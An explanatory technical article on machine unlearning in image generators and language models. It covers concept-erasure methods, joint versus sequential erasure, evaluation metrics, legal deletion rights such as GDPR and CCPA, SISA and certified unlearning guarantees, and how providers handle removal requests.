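# Testing unlearning on many concepts and repeated requests

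## What unlearning is and how a single erasure is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it lacked chosen data, knowledge or abilities, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers study it mainly in image generators, which can imitate a living painter's style or produce a real person's likeness, and in language models, which can reproduce private facts or passages from copyrighted books. The target is whatever someone wants removed. In an image generator, the target is usually a concept (a style, an object or a person), and researchers call removing it concept erasure.

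The clean way to remove something from a model is to take it out of the training data and train again, but this is usually too expensive. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, did it for version 2.0, filtering explicit pictures out of a training set of five billion images. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, reports that the experiment took 150,000 GPU-hours. The removal was still incomplete. On 4,703 test prompts, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from the older version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

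A retrained model of this kind is the standard for successful unlearning in language models. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning in text, divides the training data into a forget set to remove and a retain set to keep. Exact unlearning yields a model that behaves identically to one trained on the retain set alone. Approximate unlearning, which covers every method below, aims for similar behaviour with a small fraction of the computation.

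A visual concept has no clear forget set, because nobody can list all the pictures from which an image generator learned nudity or a painter's style. Definitions of unlearning for image generators are therefore based on outputs. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier that identifies the concept in an image. After an erasure, the classifier must not find the target concept in images generated from prompts that mention it, and it must still find every other concept that a prompt mentions. This requirement is weaker than the one for text, because a model can meet it when the tested prompts fail to elicit knowledge that remains in the weights.

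### How a prompt becomes an image

A text-to-image diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, the developers take an image, add random noise in an amount that depends on a time step $t$, and train a neural network to predict the noise they added. With $x_t$ for the noisy image, $c$ for the prompt, $\epsilon$ for the noise and $\theta$ for the network's weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

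To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it until a picture is left. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation needed by running this process on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns back into pixels at the end. Stable Diffusion follows this design.

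The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder first converts each token of the prompt (a word or part of one) into a vector, its embedding. Each cross-attention layer then computes queries $Q$ from the current image features, and keys $K=W_K c$ and values $V=W_V c$ from the embeddings, and combines them:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Matching queries with keys gives every token a weight for each region of the picture. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) displays these weights as maps. The values are what the regions then receive. In "a cat in Van Gogh style", the token "cat" acts mostly where the animal takes shape, while the painter's name can affect the whole canvas.

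$W_K$ and $W_V$ are ordinary matrices, and according to *PIU* (2026), a paper on erasing personal identities, the prompt influences the image only through them. This makes them an obvious place for an edit. If they return something neutral for "Van Gogh", the name loses its effect and the rest of the network is unchanged. But such an edit has limited reach. When Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, cross-attention contributed to the car only if the prompt contained the word "car". Self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contributed car features either way.

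At generation time the model usually makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference. The technique is called classifier-free guidance, and its strength is a number $\alpha>1$:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right]$$

### Basic methods for image generators

The crudest way to erase a concept is to train the model to increase its loss on images of that concept. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) tried this as a baseline in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The generated images became noisier as training continued, and images of closely related concepts also got worse.

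Their own method, Concept Ablation, gives the model something to draw instead. This is the anchor, a harmless replacement such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, or "painting" for Van Gogh. They generate 1,000 images from 200 anchor prompts, write the target's name into those prompts, and fine-tune the network until its prediction for the target prompt $c$ matches its prediction for the anchor prompt $a$:

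$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert \text{sg}(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,a,t))-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert\right]$$

Here $w_t$ is a weight for each time step, and sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the anchor's prediction as fixed. An additional term, the ordinary diffusion loss on the anchor images, protects the anchor. The anchor needs this protection because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat". Erasing one concept takes about five minutes.

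Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, needs neither an anchor nor prepared images, only the target's name. A frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, supplies the value that the edited model learns to predict:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t)\right]$$

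This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed, so the target's name steers the image away from the target, and $\eta$ sets how strongly. A larger $\eta$ removes more of the target but does more damage to unrelated images. In a test on nudity, $\eta=1$ removed 83% of cases and cut a classifier's accuracy on images of unrelated objects by 7%. With $\eta=3$ the figures were 88% and 14%, and with $\eta=10$ they were 92% and 34%.

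ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits targets that users name in their prompts, such as artists. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits nudity, which can appear in images even when the prompt doesn't mention it. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) adapts the same loss to flow-matching models, which are newer generators that predict a velocity, whereas older diffusion models predict noise.

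Closed-form editing needs no training loop. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, a method that takes a list of concepts to edit and a list to preserve. It calculates new key and value matrices that give each erased name the output its anchor used to get, while changing the outputs for preserved names as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the edit takes less than a minute. UCE works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026).

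An adapter leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable set beside them. The usual form is a low-rank module (LoRA), two thin matrices whose product the model adds to a large weight matrix. MACE (Lu et al., 2024) trains one LoRA adapter per concept and then fuses the adapters in a closed-form step. This hybrid takes more compute than a purely closed-form edit because every concept needs its own training run. Other methods leave the image network unchanged and fine-tune the text encoder. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that an encoder edited this way can also serve other generators that depend on it.

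### Objectives for language models

Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a language model gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Gradient ascent is training in reverse on the forget set $D_F$. Written as a loss to minimise, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The loss has no floor, since the logarithm of a shrinking probability falls without limit. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use a small linear classifier to show that the gradient for an example keeps a constant size even after the model has unlearned it, so every further step moves the model as far as the last one did. They saw the effect when they removed 5% of the data in TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies. General performance soon dropped to zero and the model wrote gibberish. This is collapse, a loss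 of general ability so severe that outputs on unrelated prompts turn into noise or nonsense.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their repair. It borrows from preference training, in which developers show a model a preferred and a rejected answer, and keeps only the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

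If $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets, the gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start of training, $r=1$ and the factor is 1. As the answer becomes less likely, the factor shrinks towards 0, so examples that are already unlearned contribute almost nothing to the update. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the factor approaches 1 for any $r$, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. NPO can still collapse, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

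Neither loss contains anything that protects the rest of the model, so most methods add a term for the retain set $D_R$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The forget term can be gradient ascent or NPO, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on retention. A common alternative for the retain term penalises divergence between the edited and original models' predictions on the retain set. Adapters exist for language models as well, but Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) object to them in *FIT to Forget* because the unchanged base weights still hold the forget set's information, which may later be reactivated.

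### Four test conditions

In the simplest test, researchers remove one target and measure the result. In joint erasure, they know several targets in advance and remove them all in one edit to the original weights. In sequential erasure, which many papers call continual unlearning, requests arrive one at a time and each edit starts from the model produced by the previous one. A fourth kind of test combines erasure with other modifications of the same model.

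The difference between joint and sequential erasure is easiest to see in the update rules. Below, $M$ is a language model, $U$ is the unlearning procedure, $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are the first $n$ targets, and $D_1,\dots,D_n$ are their forget sets.

| | Joint erasure | Sequential erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights for request $n$ | $\theta_0$ (original) | $\theta_{n-1}$ (already edited) |
| Image generator | $\theta_n=\arg\min_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta,\{c_1,\dots,c_n\})$ | $\theta_n=\arg\min_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta,\{c_n\})$ |
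| Language model | $M_n=U(M_0,\,D_1\cup\dots\cup D_n)$ | $M_n=U(M_{n-1},\,D_n)$ |

For $n=1$ the columns are identical. From the second request on, joint erasure has to repeat the work on all earlier targets, while sequential erasure only has to process the new one. But the sequential loss has no term for earlier targets and no term that keeps the weights near $\theta_0$. The distance between the edited and the original weights, $\lVert\theta_n-\theta_0\rVert_2$, is called drift. A sequence of edits must also keep the targets of earlier requests erased, and the return of removed content is called rebound. Interference is the broader term for any effect of one edit on other targets, on earlier edits or on unrelated content.

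Erasure can be combined with other changes to a model. Gandikota and colleagues used one UCE edit to erase artists' styles, even out the gender and race of people in pictures of professions, and tone down explicit content. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) combines erasure with the training that follows compression. The usual pipeline shrinks the model, restores its quality by further training, and only then erases. The paper instead alternates ESD steps with ordinary training steps.

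### What researchers measure

| Measure | What it records | Good direction |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning accuracy (UA) | Share of images from prompts with the target in which a classifier does not find it | Up |
| In-domain retention accuracy (RA-I) | Share of images in which the classifier finds a retained concept of the target's own kind, e.g. another style | Up |
| Cross-domain retention accuracy (RA-C) | The same for retained concepts of another kind, e.g. objects after the erasure of a style | Up |
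| CLIP score | Similarity between an image and a text | Down for the target, up for everything else |
| FID | Statistical distance between a set of generated images and a reference set | Down |
| Forget accuracy (text) | How well the model reproduces or answers questions about the forget set | Down, to the level of a retrained model |
| Retain accuracy (text) | The same for the retain set | Up |

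CLIP is a model that places images and texts in one vector space, so the closeness of two vectors measures how well an image fits a text. FID compares the overall statistics of two large sets of images. Both scores average over many prompts, so they can hide local damage. For example, the ESD model with nudity erased at $\eta=1$ lost 7% of its accuracy on unrelated objects. Yet on 30,000 ordinary captions its FID was 13.68, better than the original model's 14.50, and its CLIP score barely changed (0.1585 against 0.1592).

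Some researchers use human raters instead. Gandikota and colleagues had 13 participants rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that an image came from the same artist as five genuine works. Imitations by the unedited model averaged 3.21, and images by the model edited with ESD-x averaged 1.12. Other genuine works by the artist averaged only 3.85, which shows that people judge style imprecisely.

For text, forget accuracy can be too low. Lee and colleagues trained a language model on news articles and scored its answers by their word overlap with the correct ones. The original model scored 63.9 on the forget set, and a model retrained without the forget set articles still scored 33.1, because some answers can be guessed from general knowledge. Gradient ascent scored 0.0 on the forget set, but it also scored 0.0 on the retain set, where the original and retrained models both scored about 55.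 Overshooting can also harm privacy, because an abnormally high loss on a document can reveal that the document was in the training data.

### Erasing Van Gogh: one complete test

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built *UnlearnCanvas*, a test bed for erasing styles and objects. They collected photographs of 20 kinds of object and used a commercial service to redraw each one in 60 styles. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results and trained classifiers to recognise the styles and objects. These artificial styles are easier to classify than those of real paintings. A classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks, assigned only 56.7% of generated images to the intended style, compared with 98% for UnlearnCanvas. A measured loss of "Van Gogh" is therefore unlikely to be a classifier's mistake, though the style being tested is the redrawing service's version of Van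 Gogh.

Suppose a researcher erases "Van Gogh" with Concept Ablation, using "painting" as the anchor, and then gives the edited model prompts of the form "A cat image in Van Gogh style". Lee and colleagues, who use the same test bed, generate five images with different random seeds for each of eight objects, 40 in all. Unlearning accuracy is the share of these images that the classifier assigns to a style other than Van Gogh's. If it assigns two of the 40 to Van Gogh's style, the score is 95%.

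The test then uses prompts that should work as before. "A cat image in Cartoon style" tests retention in both domains. The style classifier should return "Cartoon" and the object classifier "cat". A cat without the cartoon look suggests that the erasure has interfered with other styles. If the cat is unrecognisable, the damage has spread to objects.

Retention prompts can show differences that can't be seen with the Van Gogh prompts. Both versions of ESD remove Van Gogh's style, but Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD-u also removes features of that style from pictures in other artists' styles, while ESD-x leaves those pictures nearly unchanged. Concept Ablation has milder side effects of the same sort. Kumari and colleagues found that removing Van Gogh sometimes made pictures in Monet's style worse.

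Unlearning accuracy should never be the only metric, because it counts any image without the target as a success. A model that outputs grey noise for every prompt would score close to 100%.

The choice of prompts is a larger gap. Kumari and colleagues report that their model, with "Van Gogh" erased, still produced his *Starry Night* when the prompt gave the painting's title. They could erase the title too, but only after noticing the problem. Misspelled names also evaded the erasure when they had tuned only the text embedding, but much less so when they had tuned the cross-attention layers. The two 2023 teams disagree about users who have the model's weights. The ESD paper claims that such users cannot circumvent the erasure, whereas Kumari and colleagues concede that such users could train the concept back in. A test with fixed prompts cannot settle this disagreement because it does not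 change the weights after the edit.

Results for one target also don't reliably predict results for another. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten object classes, each in a separate copy of the model. Erasing "French horn" cut the share of recognisable images of that class from 99.6% to 0.4%, but the average for the other nine classes also fell, from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" cut its share only from 73.8% to 54.2%, and the average for the other classes fell by about seven points. A test on a single class could therefore mislead readers about both how thoroughly the method erases and how much it damages other classes.

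A good score on erasing Van Gogh also does not predict how a second or a tenth edit would affect the same model. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, Concept Ablation scored well on the first request, but the model lost unrelated concepts after only a few more.

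## Deletion requests in law, in practice and in early unlearning research

Companies handled deletion requests one at a time for years before anyone tried to erase a style from an image generator. In 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case against Google, known as Google Spain, that people can ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their name if their privacy outweighs the public's interest in the information. According to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026), this ruling gave the right to be forgotten legal force for the first time. In 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, extended the right from search engines to all data controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data.

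Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a conditional right to erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's privacy authorities, sets out the conditions in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A request needs one of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent, unlawful processing or data that the controller no longer needs. The controller can refuse if one of five exceptions applies, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. According to *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), by the French privacy authority CNIL, the controller must respond within one month but can take two more if the requests are complex or numerous. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in effect since 2020, lets Californians ask a business to delete personal information it has collected from them. The business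 has 45 days to respond and can extend this once by another 45.

These deadlines make deletion a sequential problem. The clock starts when a person's request arrives, and the controller doesn't know who will write next.

### How many requests arrive, and when

The longest public record of deletion requests comes from web search. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* counts 1,728,375 requests between late May 2014 and mid-February 2025, covering 6,809,234 web addresses. The first recorded week brought 27,441 requests. The rate had fallen to about 2,300 a week by 2019, but in 2024 it was about 3,400. Weekly totals in 2024 ranged from 2,300 just before the new year to about 4,500 in early September. The rate can also change quickly, as in Poland, where requests rose from roughly 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025 (Polskie Radio, *Surge in Polish requests to remove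 search results*, 2026).

The requests are unevenly distributed and they overlap. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) analysed the first five years of Google's data, which covered 502,648 requesters. The thousand most active requesters, mostly law firms and reputation managers, submitted 16.3% of the requested web addresses, while about three quarters of the others submitted five or fewer. A thousand websites accounted for 39.4% of the addresses. Some requests concern several people, and in one case Google delisted a 2003 Croatian news article for every family member it mentioned. Google's common reasons for refusing to delist also include duplicate addresses.

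Some deletions have to be undone. Bertram and colleagues describe a businessman who had 150 web addresses delisted from Google after sending documents that appeared to show he had been acquitted of benefit fraud. Google's reviewers later found that the documents were forged and restored all 150 addresses.

Most organisations receive far fewer requests than this. Of the 764 controllers that answered the EDPB survey, the majority received no erasure requests in two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. The sample was not random, since national authorities chose whom to contact and more than half of the answers came from public bodies. A developer who trains on pages scraped from the whole web is probably in a position closer to Google's than to a town council's. But we can't infer from the delisting counts how many people would ask for removal from a model.

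Delisting is also much easier than unlearning. Google hides a link from searches for a person's name, and the page stays online. Google's median time to decide a request fell from 85 days in the first two months to six days after January 2017, and human judgement took up that time. Each decision is a separate entry that reviewers can add or withdraw without affecting any other. In a trained model, all the examples have shaped the same weights, so there is no separate entry to withdraw.

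### Exact deletion from simple models

Cao and Yang (2015) introduced the term machine unlearning in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They observed that many learning algorithms need only a small number of sums computed from the training data. A simple spam filter, for example, may record that a certain word occurred in 120 of 400 spam messages. If the owner of one of those 120 messages wants it deleted, the filter subtracts one from both totals, leaving 119 of 399. The result is identical to retraining without the message, the computation needed doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, and the procedure can be repeated for any number of requests.

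The equality depends on the sums being fixed in advance. A neural network also learns from sums, because each training step adds up gradients over a batch of examples. But those gradients depend on the current weights, which depend on every earlier batch. Removing an example used in step 10 changes the gradients at step 11 and every later step, so there is no stored total to subtract it from.

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) made the stream of requests explicit in *Making AI Forget You*. In their online setting, deletion requests arrive one by one, and the model must process each of them before the next. They measure efficiency by amortised cost, the total computation for all requests divided by their number. For a learning algorithm $A$, a dataset $D$ and a deletion procedure $U$, the requirement after each request $z_k$ is

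$$U(\theta_{k-1},z_k)\ \overset{d}{=}\ A(D\setminus\{z_1,\dots,z_k\})$$

The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data would give different weights, and requiring identical weights would make no sense. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the same criterion for exact unlearning and stresses that agreement on a finite set of prompts doesn't satisfy it.

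Ginart and colleagues met the requirement for $k$-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into groups around central points. One of their two methods rounds each centre to a grid. Deleting a single point from a large group barely moves the group's average, so the rounded centre usually stays the same and the model needs no retraining. If the rounded centre does change, the method retrains from scratch. Across six datasets, the two methods reduced the computation needed for deletion by a factor of over 100 on average, with groups of similar quality. Rounding works here because a $k$-means model consists of a few averages computed over a few rounds. A large generator has billions of weights and goes through many training steps, so one deletion would almost certainly change at least one rounded value.

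### SISA training

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a method that works for neural networks. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. To shorten retraining further, the developer splits each shard into slices, trains the model on them in stages, and saves a checkpoint after each stage. Retraining can then start from the last checkpoint before the deleted example appeared.

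The guarantee is exact and doesn't depend on the shape of the loss. No remaining model was trained on the deleted example, so the ensemble has the same distribution as a new SISA ensemble trained without it, provided that the requests don't depend on how the developer assigned examples to shards. A single model trained on all the remaining data might be more accurate.

How much SISA saves depends on how many requests the developer handles at once. Suppose there are 20 equal shards and $K$ deletions fall on them at random. One deletion misses a given shard with probability 0.95, and all $K$ miss it with probability $0.95^K$. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

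$$20\left(1-0.95^K\right)$$

| Requests $K$ | Shards to retrain, one batch | Shard retrainings, one request at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | about 12.8 | 20 |
| 100 | about 19.9 | 100 |

If retraining a shard takes a twentieth of the compute of a full training run, a batch of 20 requests takes about 64% of the compute of a full run, and a batch of 100 takes almost as much as a full run. Handling the 100 requests separately would take as much compute as five full runs. Waiting for a larger batch reduces the compute per request, but people then wait longer for their data to be removed.

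More shards help only up to a point. At 3,400 requests a week, Google's rate in 2024, a developer would need about 32,000 shards for a week's requests to affect no more than a tenth of them, even if each request concerned just one training example. With a training set of five billion images, the size of the set that the makers of Stable Diffusion filtered for version 2.0, each model would have roughly 155,000 images to train on. A person's data are also rarely all in one place. If five pictures of the same person are scattered at random across 20 shards, a request to delete them affects 4.5 shards on average. A developer could reduce that number by putting the data most likely to attract requests into the same few shards, but would have to predict those requests before training.

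SISA's measured savings over full retraining were moderate. It made deletion 4.63 times faster on a dataset of shopping records, 2.45 times faster on one of house-number photographs, and 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where accuracy fell slightly.

SISA faces practical obstacles when applied to a large image generator. The models in a SISA ensemble can vote on whether a photograph shows a cat, but there is no obvious way to take a majority vote over 20 different pictures. Running 20 large models for every prompt also takes a lot of compute, and each model would have been trained on only a twentieth of the data. The developer also has to choose SISA before training begins, so it can't be applied to a model already trained in the usual way.

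### Guarantees for long sequences

Later work replaced exact equality with a formal version of approximate unlearning. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[\text{edited}\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\text{retrained}\in S]+\delta$$

and the same inequality holds with the two models exchanged. Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that they are nearly indistinguishable. The form comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result.

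Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) gave such a guarantee for arbitrarily long sequences of deletions and additions in *Descent-to-Delete*. After each request, their basic method takes a few ordinary gradient steps on the remaining data, then adds random noise before publishing the model. Neither the running time per deletion nor the error grows with the length of the sequence.

The argument depends on the loss being convex. In the easiest case it is strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Deleting one of $n$ examples moves this lowest point by at most a distance $s$ of about $G/(\mu n)$, where $G$ limits the gradient from one example and $\mu$ measures how steeply the bowl curves. A round of gradient steps then multiplies the distance between the weights and the new lowest point by a factor $\rho<1$. If $e_k$ is that distance after the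 $k$-th request,

$$e_k\le\rho\,(e_{k-1}+s)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad e_k\le\rho^k e_0+\frac{\rho s}{1-\rho}$$

If $\rho=1/2$ and training starts at the lowest point, the error never exceeds $s$, however many requests the model has processed, as long as the dataset doesn't shrink much. Retraining would end near the same lowest point, so a fixed amount of noise can hide the remaining difference.

The paper also distinguishes a weak guarantee, which covers only the published model, from a strong one, which also covers the developer's private copy. Under the weak guarantee, the developer may continue from a private copy without noise. The weak guarantee is easier to provide, but it offers little protection if someone steals or subpoenas that copy.

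The loss of a deep network has many minima, so gradient steps do not necessarily bring the weights closer to where retraining would have ended, and the bound on accumulated error no longer holds. Gradient ascent and ESD, the unlearning steps for generators described above, also differ from *Descent-to-Delete* in that they push the model away from a target instead of continuing normal training without the deleted data.

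Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) found that the guarantees that didn't rely on convexity covered only people who decide what to delete without looking at the published models. Their paper, *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, considers people who do look and then request deletion, for example because they dislike what a model reveals about them.

SISA's guarantee can fail when deletion requests depend on the published models. Suppose that these models reveal which people are in shard 1, and all of them then ask to be deleted. SISA leaves shard 1 empty and the other 19 untouched, whereas retraining from scratch would spread the remaining people over all 20 shards. An observer could therefore distinguish the edited ensemble from a retrained one, and the pattern would carry information about the people who left. Gupta and colleagues demonstrated a working attack on SISA that uses this weakness, with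 standard image datasets. Their remedy uses differential privacy to limit what the published outputs reveal about the developer's random choices, such as the assignment to shards. A guarantee for requests made without knowledge of the model then also covers, in a somewhat weaker form, requests that depend on it.

This kind of dependence is normal in practice. People usually ask Google to delist a page after seeing it in the results for their name. For language models, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) suggests that a developer may ask people for prompts that they believe show the model has memorised their data. However, the remedy is hard to apply to large generators because it needs both an underlying deletion method with a proven guarantee, such as retraining shards, and privacy noise in what the developer publishes.

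In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) define deletion capacity as the largest number of training examples that an algorithm can unlearn while its expected loss on new data stays within a small margin (0.01) of the best possible. For convex losses, with $n$ training examples and $d$ weights, their algorithm has a capacity of at least the order of $n/d^{1/4}$. Training with differential privacy, after which the model needs no changes for up to a certain number of deletions, generally guarantees only about $n/d^{1/2}$. Ignoring constants, with a million examples and 10,000 weights, their algorithm could handle 100,000 deletions and differential privacy 10,000.

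Their algorithm removes a set $Z$ of $m$ examples in one step. It estimates where the lowest point of the loss has moved and adds noise:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{1}{n-m}\,H^{-1}\sum_{z\in Z}\nabla f(\theta,z)+\text{noise}$$

Here $f$ is the loss on one example and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss on the remaining data. At this point the developer needs only stored statistics about the remaining data, not the data itself. But for a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries, too many to store in full. The theorem also assumes a convex loss with a smoothly changing Hessian. And because $Z$ is one set removed from the original model, deletion capacity describes a single batch of deletions, not how many separate edits a model can withstand.

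These guarantees all cover identifiable training examples. Xu and colleagues point out in their survey that a request to remove a fact or an ability from a language model need not identify any examples, because the model may have learned it from unknown records. A painter's style in an image generator has no clear forget set either.

### What happens to requests about generative models

European regulators have said that the right to erasure can apply to a trained model. At the request of the Irish authority, EDPB (2024) issued an opinion on when an AI model counts as anonymous. CNIL interprets the opinion to mean that people can exercise their rights only over the training data if the model is anonymous, but also over the model itself if it is not. According to CNIL, large language models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous, because they can provide information about real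 people. If a developer broke data protection law during training, authorities may order the developer to delete the dataset or retrain the model, according to the law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*.

In the same guidance, CNIL acknowledges that compliance is difficult because developers generally cannot yet find everything a model has memorised about a particular person, retraining is expensive and delicate, and filters are imperfect. Whether a developer has to act therefore depends on weighing the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost and feasibility of the remedy. A false claim that someone committed a crime would be a strong reason to act.

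CNIL's 2024 consultation draft proposed that developers delete the data from the training set, retrain periodically to cover several requests at once, and give users the new version, if necessary with a contract that requires them to install it. Handling requests in batches is the same compromise as in the SISA example. The final recommendations keep periodic retraining, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, a trade-press report. Where retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL recommends robust filters or other measures on the outputs, and it prefers general rules against producing personal data to a simple list of blocked names.

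Blocking a name can cause trouble for other people who share it. In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that it stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

When OpenAI announced the image generator DALL·E 3 in 2023, it said the system would decline prompts that asked for the style of a living artist, and that creators could opt their images out of the training of future models. The opt-out does not change a model that has already been trained on the images.

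Video generators led to disputes over characters and likenesses. When OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, it expected rights-holders to opt out if they didn't want their characters to appear. Within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them finer control, closer to an opt-in system. In October, after users had made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI and his estate announced that the company had paused depictions of him while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also allowed representatives of other recently deceased public figures to request that it exclude those figures' likenesses. Such blocks can take effect quickly and are easy to lift, so they suit a stream of requests better than retraining does.

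They do not remove what the model has learned. Xu and colleagues call such blocking behavioural suppression, because the information may still be recoverable. They also warn that removing information from a model's weights would not be enough for a whole product, since it can persist in search indexes, caches and the stored memories of AI agents. As CNIL notes, personal data in a chatbot's answer may come from a live web search, and the model itself may have memorised nothing about the person.

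None of these OpenAI measures edits the weights of a deployed model, so they are not evidence that any provider has handled a stream of individual deletion requests by editing weights. A provider could have done so without announcing it. Someone who tries a few ordinary prompts could not tell whether an effective filter was blocking the information or the weights no longer contained it.

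## Why tests settled on one target or one batch

In 2019, Ginart and colleagues defined data deletion in terms of requests that arrive one by one. When researchers took up unlearning for generative models in 2023, they still cited repeated requests as a motive but mostly left them out of their experiments. Kumari and colleagues argue that creators should be able to opt out of a large model "at any time", yet their main tests remove one target from a fresh copy of the model, or four targets at once. Research on image classifiers had a similar gap. In 2024, Grimes, Abidi and colleagues, in *Gone but Not Forgotten*, looked for earlier papers that measured a model's accuracy over repeated unlearning and found one, on language models.

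### The first test designs

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD by making a separate edited model for each target. The targets were nudity, ten classes of object, and the styles of four modern artists and one manga series.

Kumari and colleagues tested Concept Ablation on sixteen targets, one at a time: four characters or animals (Grumpy Cat, Snoopy, Nemo and R2D2), four painters' styles, and eight memorised training images. On average, the share of outputs closely matching a memorised image fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. They also removed all four characters from one model and all four styles from another, which required only longer training on the combined data. The targets became about as hard to recognise as after single erasures, and accuracy on related concepts was largely preserved.

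The early tests for language models followed the same pattern. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the most popular ones. "Who's Harry Potter?", which Eldan and Russinovich introduced in 2023, has one target, the book series. TOFU has 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. The tester fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then removes 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors as a batch. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has a broader target, expert knowledge that could help someone build a bioweapon or launch a cyberattack.

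| Test | Targets | Removal | Main evidence of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1 per model | One edit | Nudity detector, object classifier, human raters |
| Concept Ablation | 1 per model, plus two tests with 4 | One edit | CLIP scores, image similarity |
| Who's Harry Potter? | 1 book series | One edit | 300 questions, with GPT-4 grading answers from 0 to 5 |
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 authors | One batch | Questions about the removed authors |
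| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in three fields | One batch | Multiple-choice accuracy |

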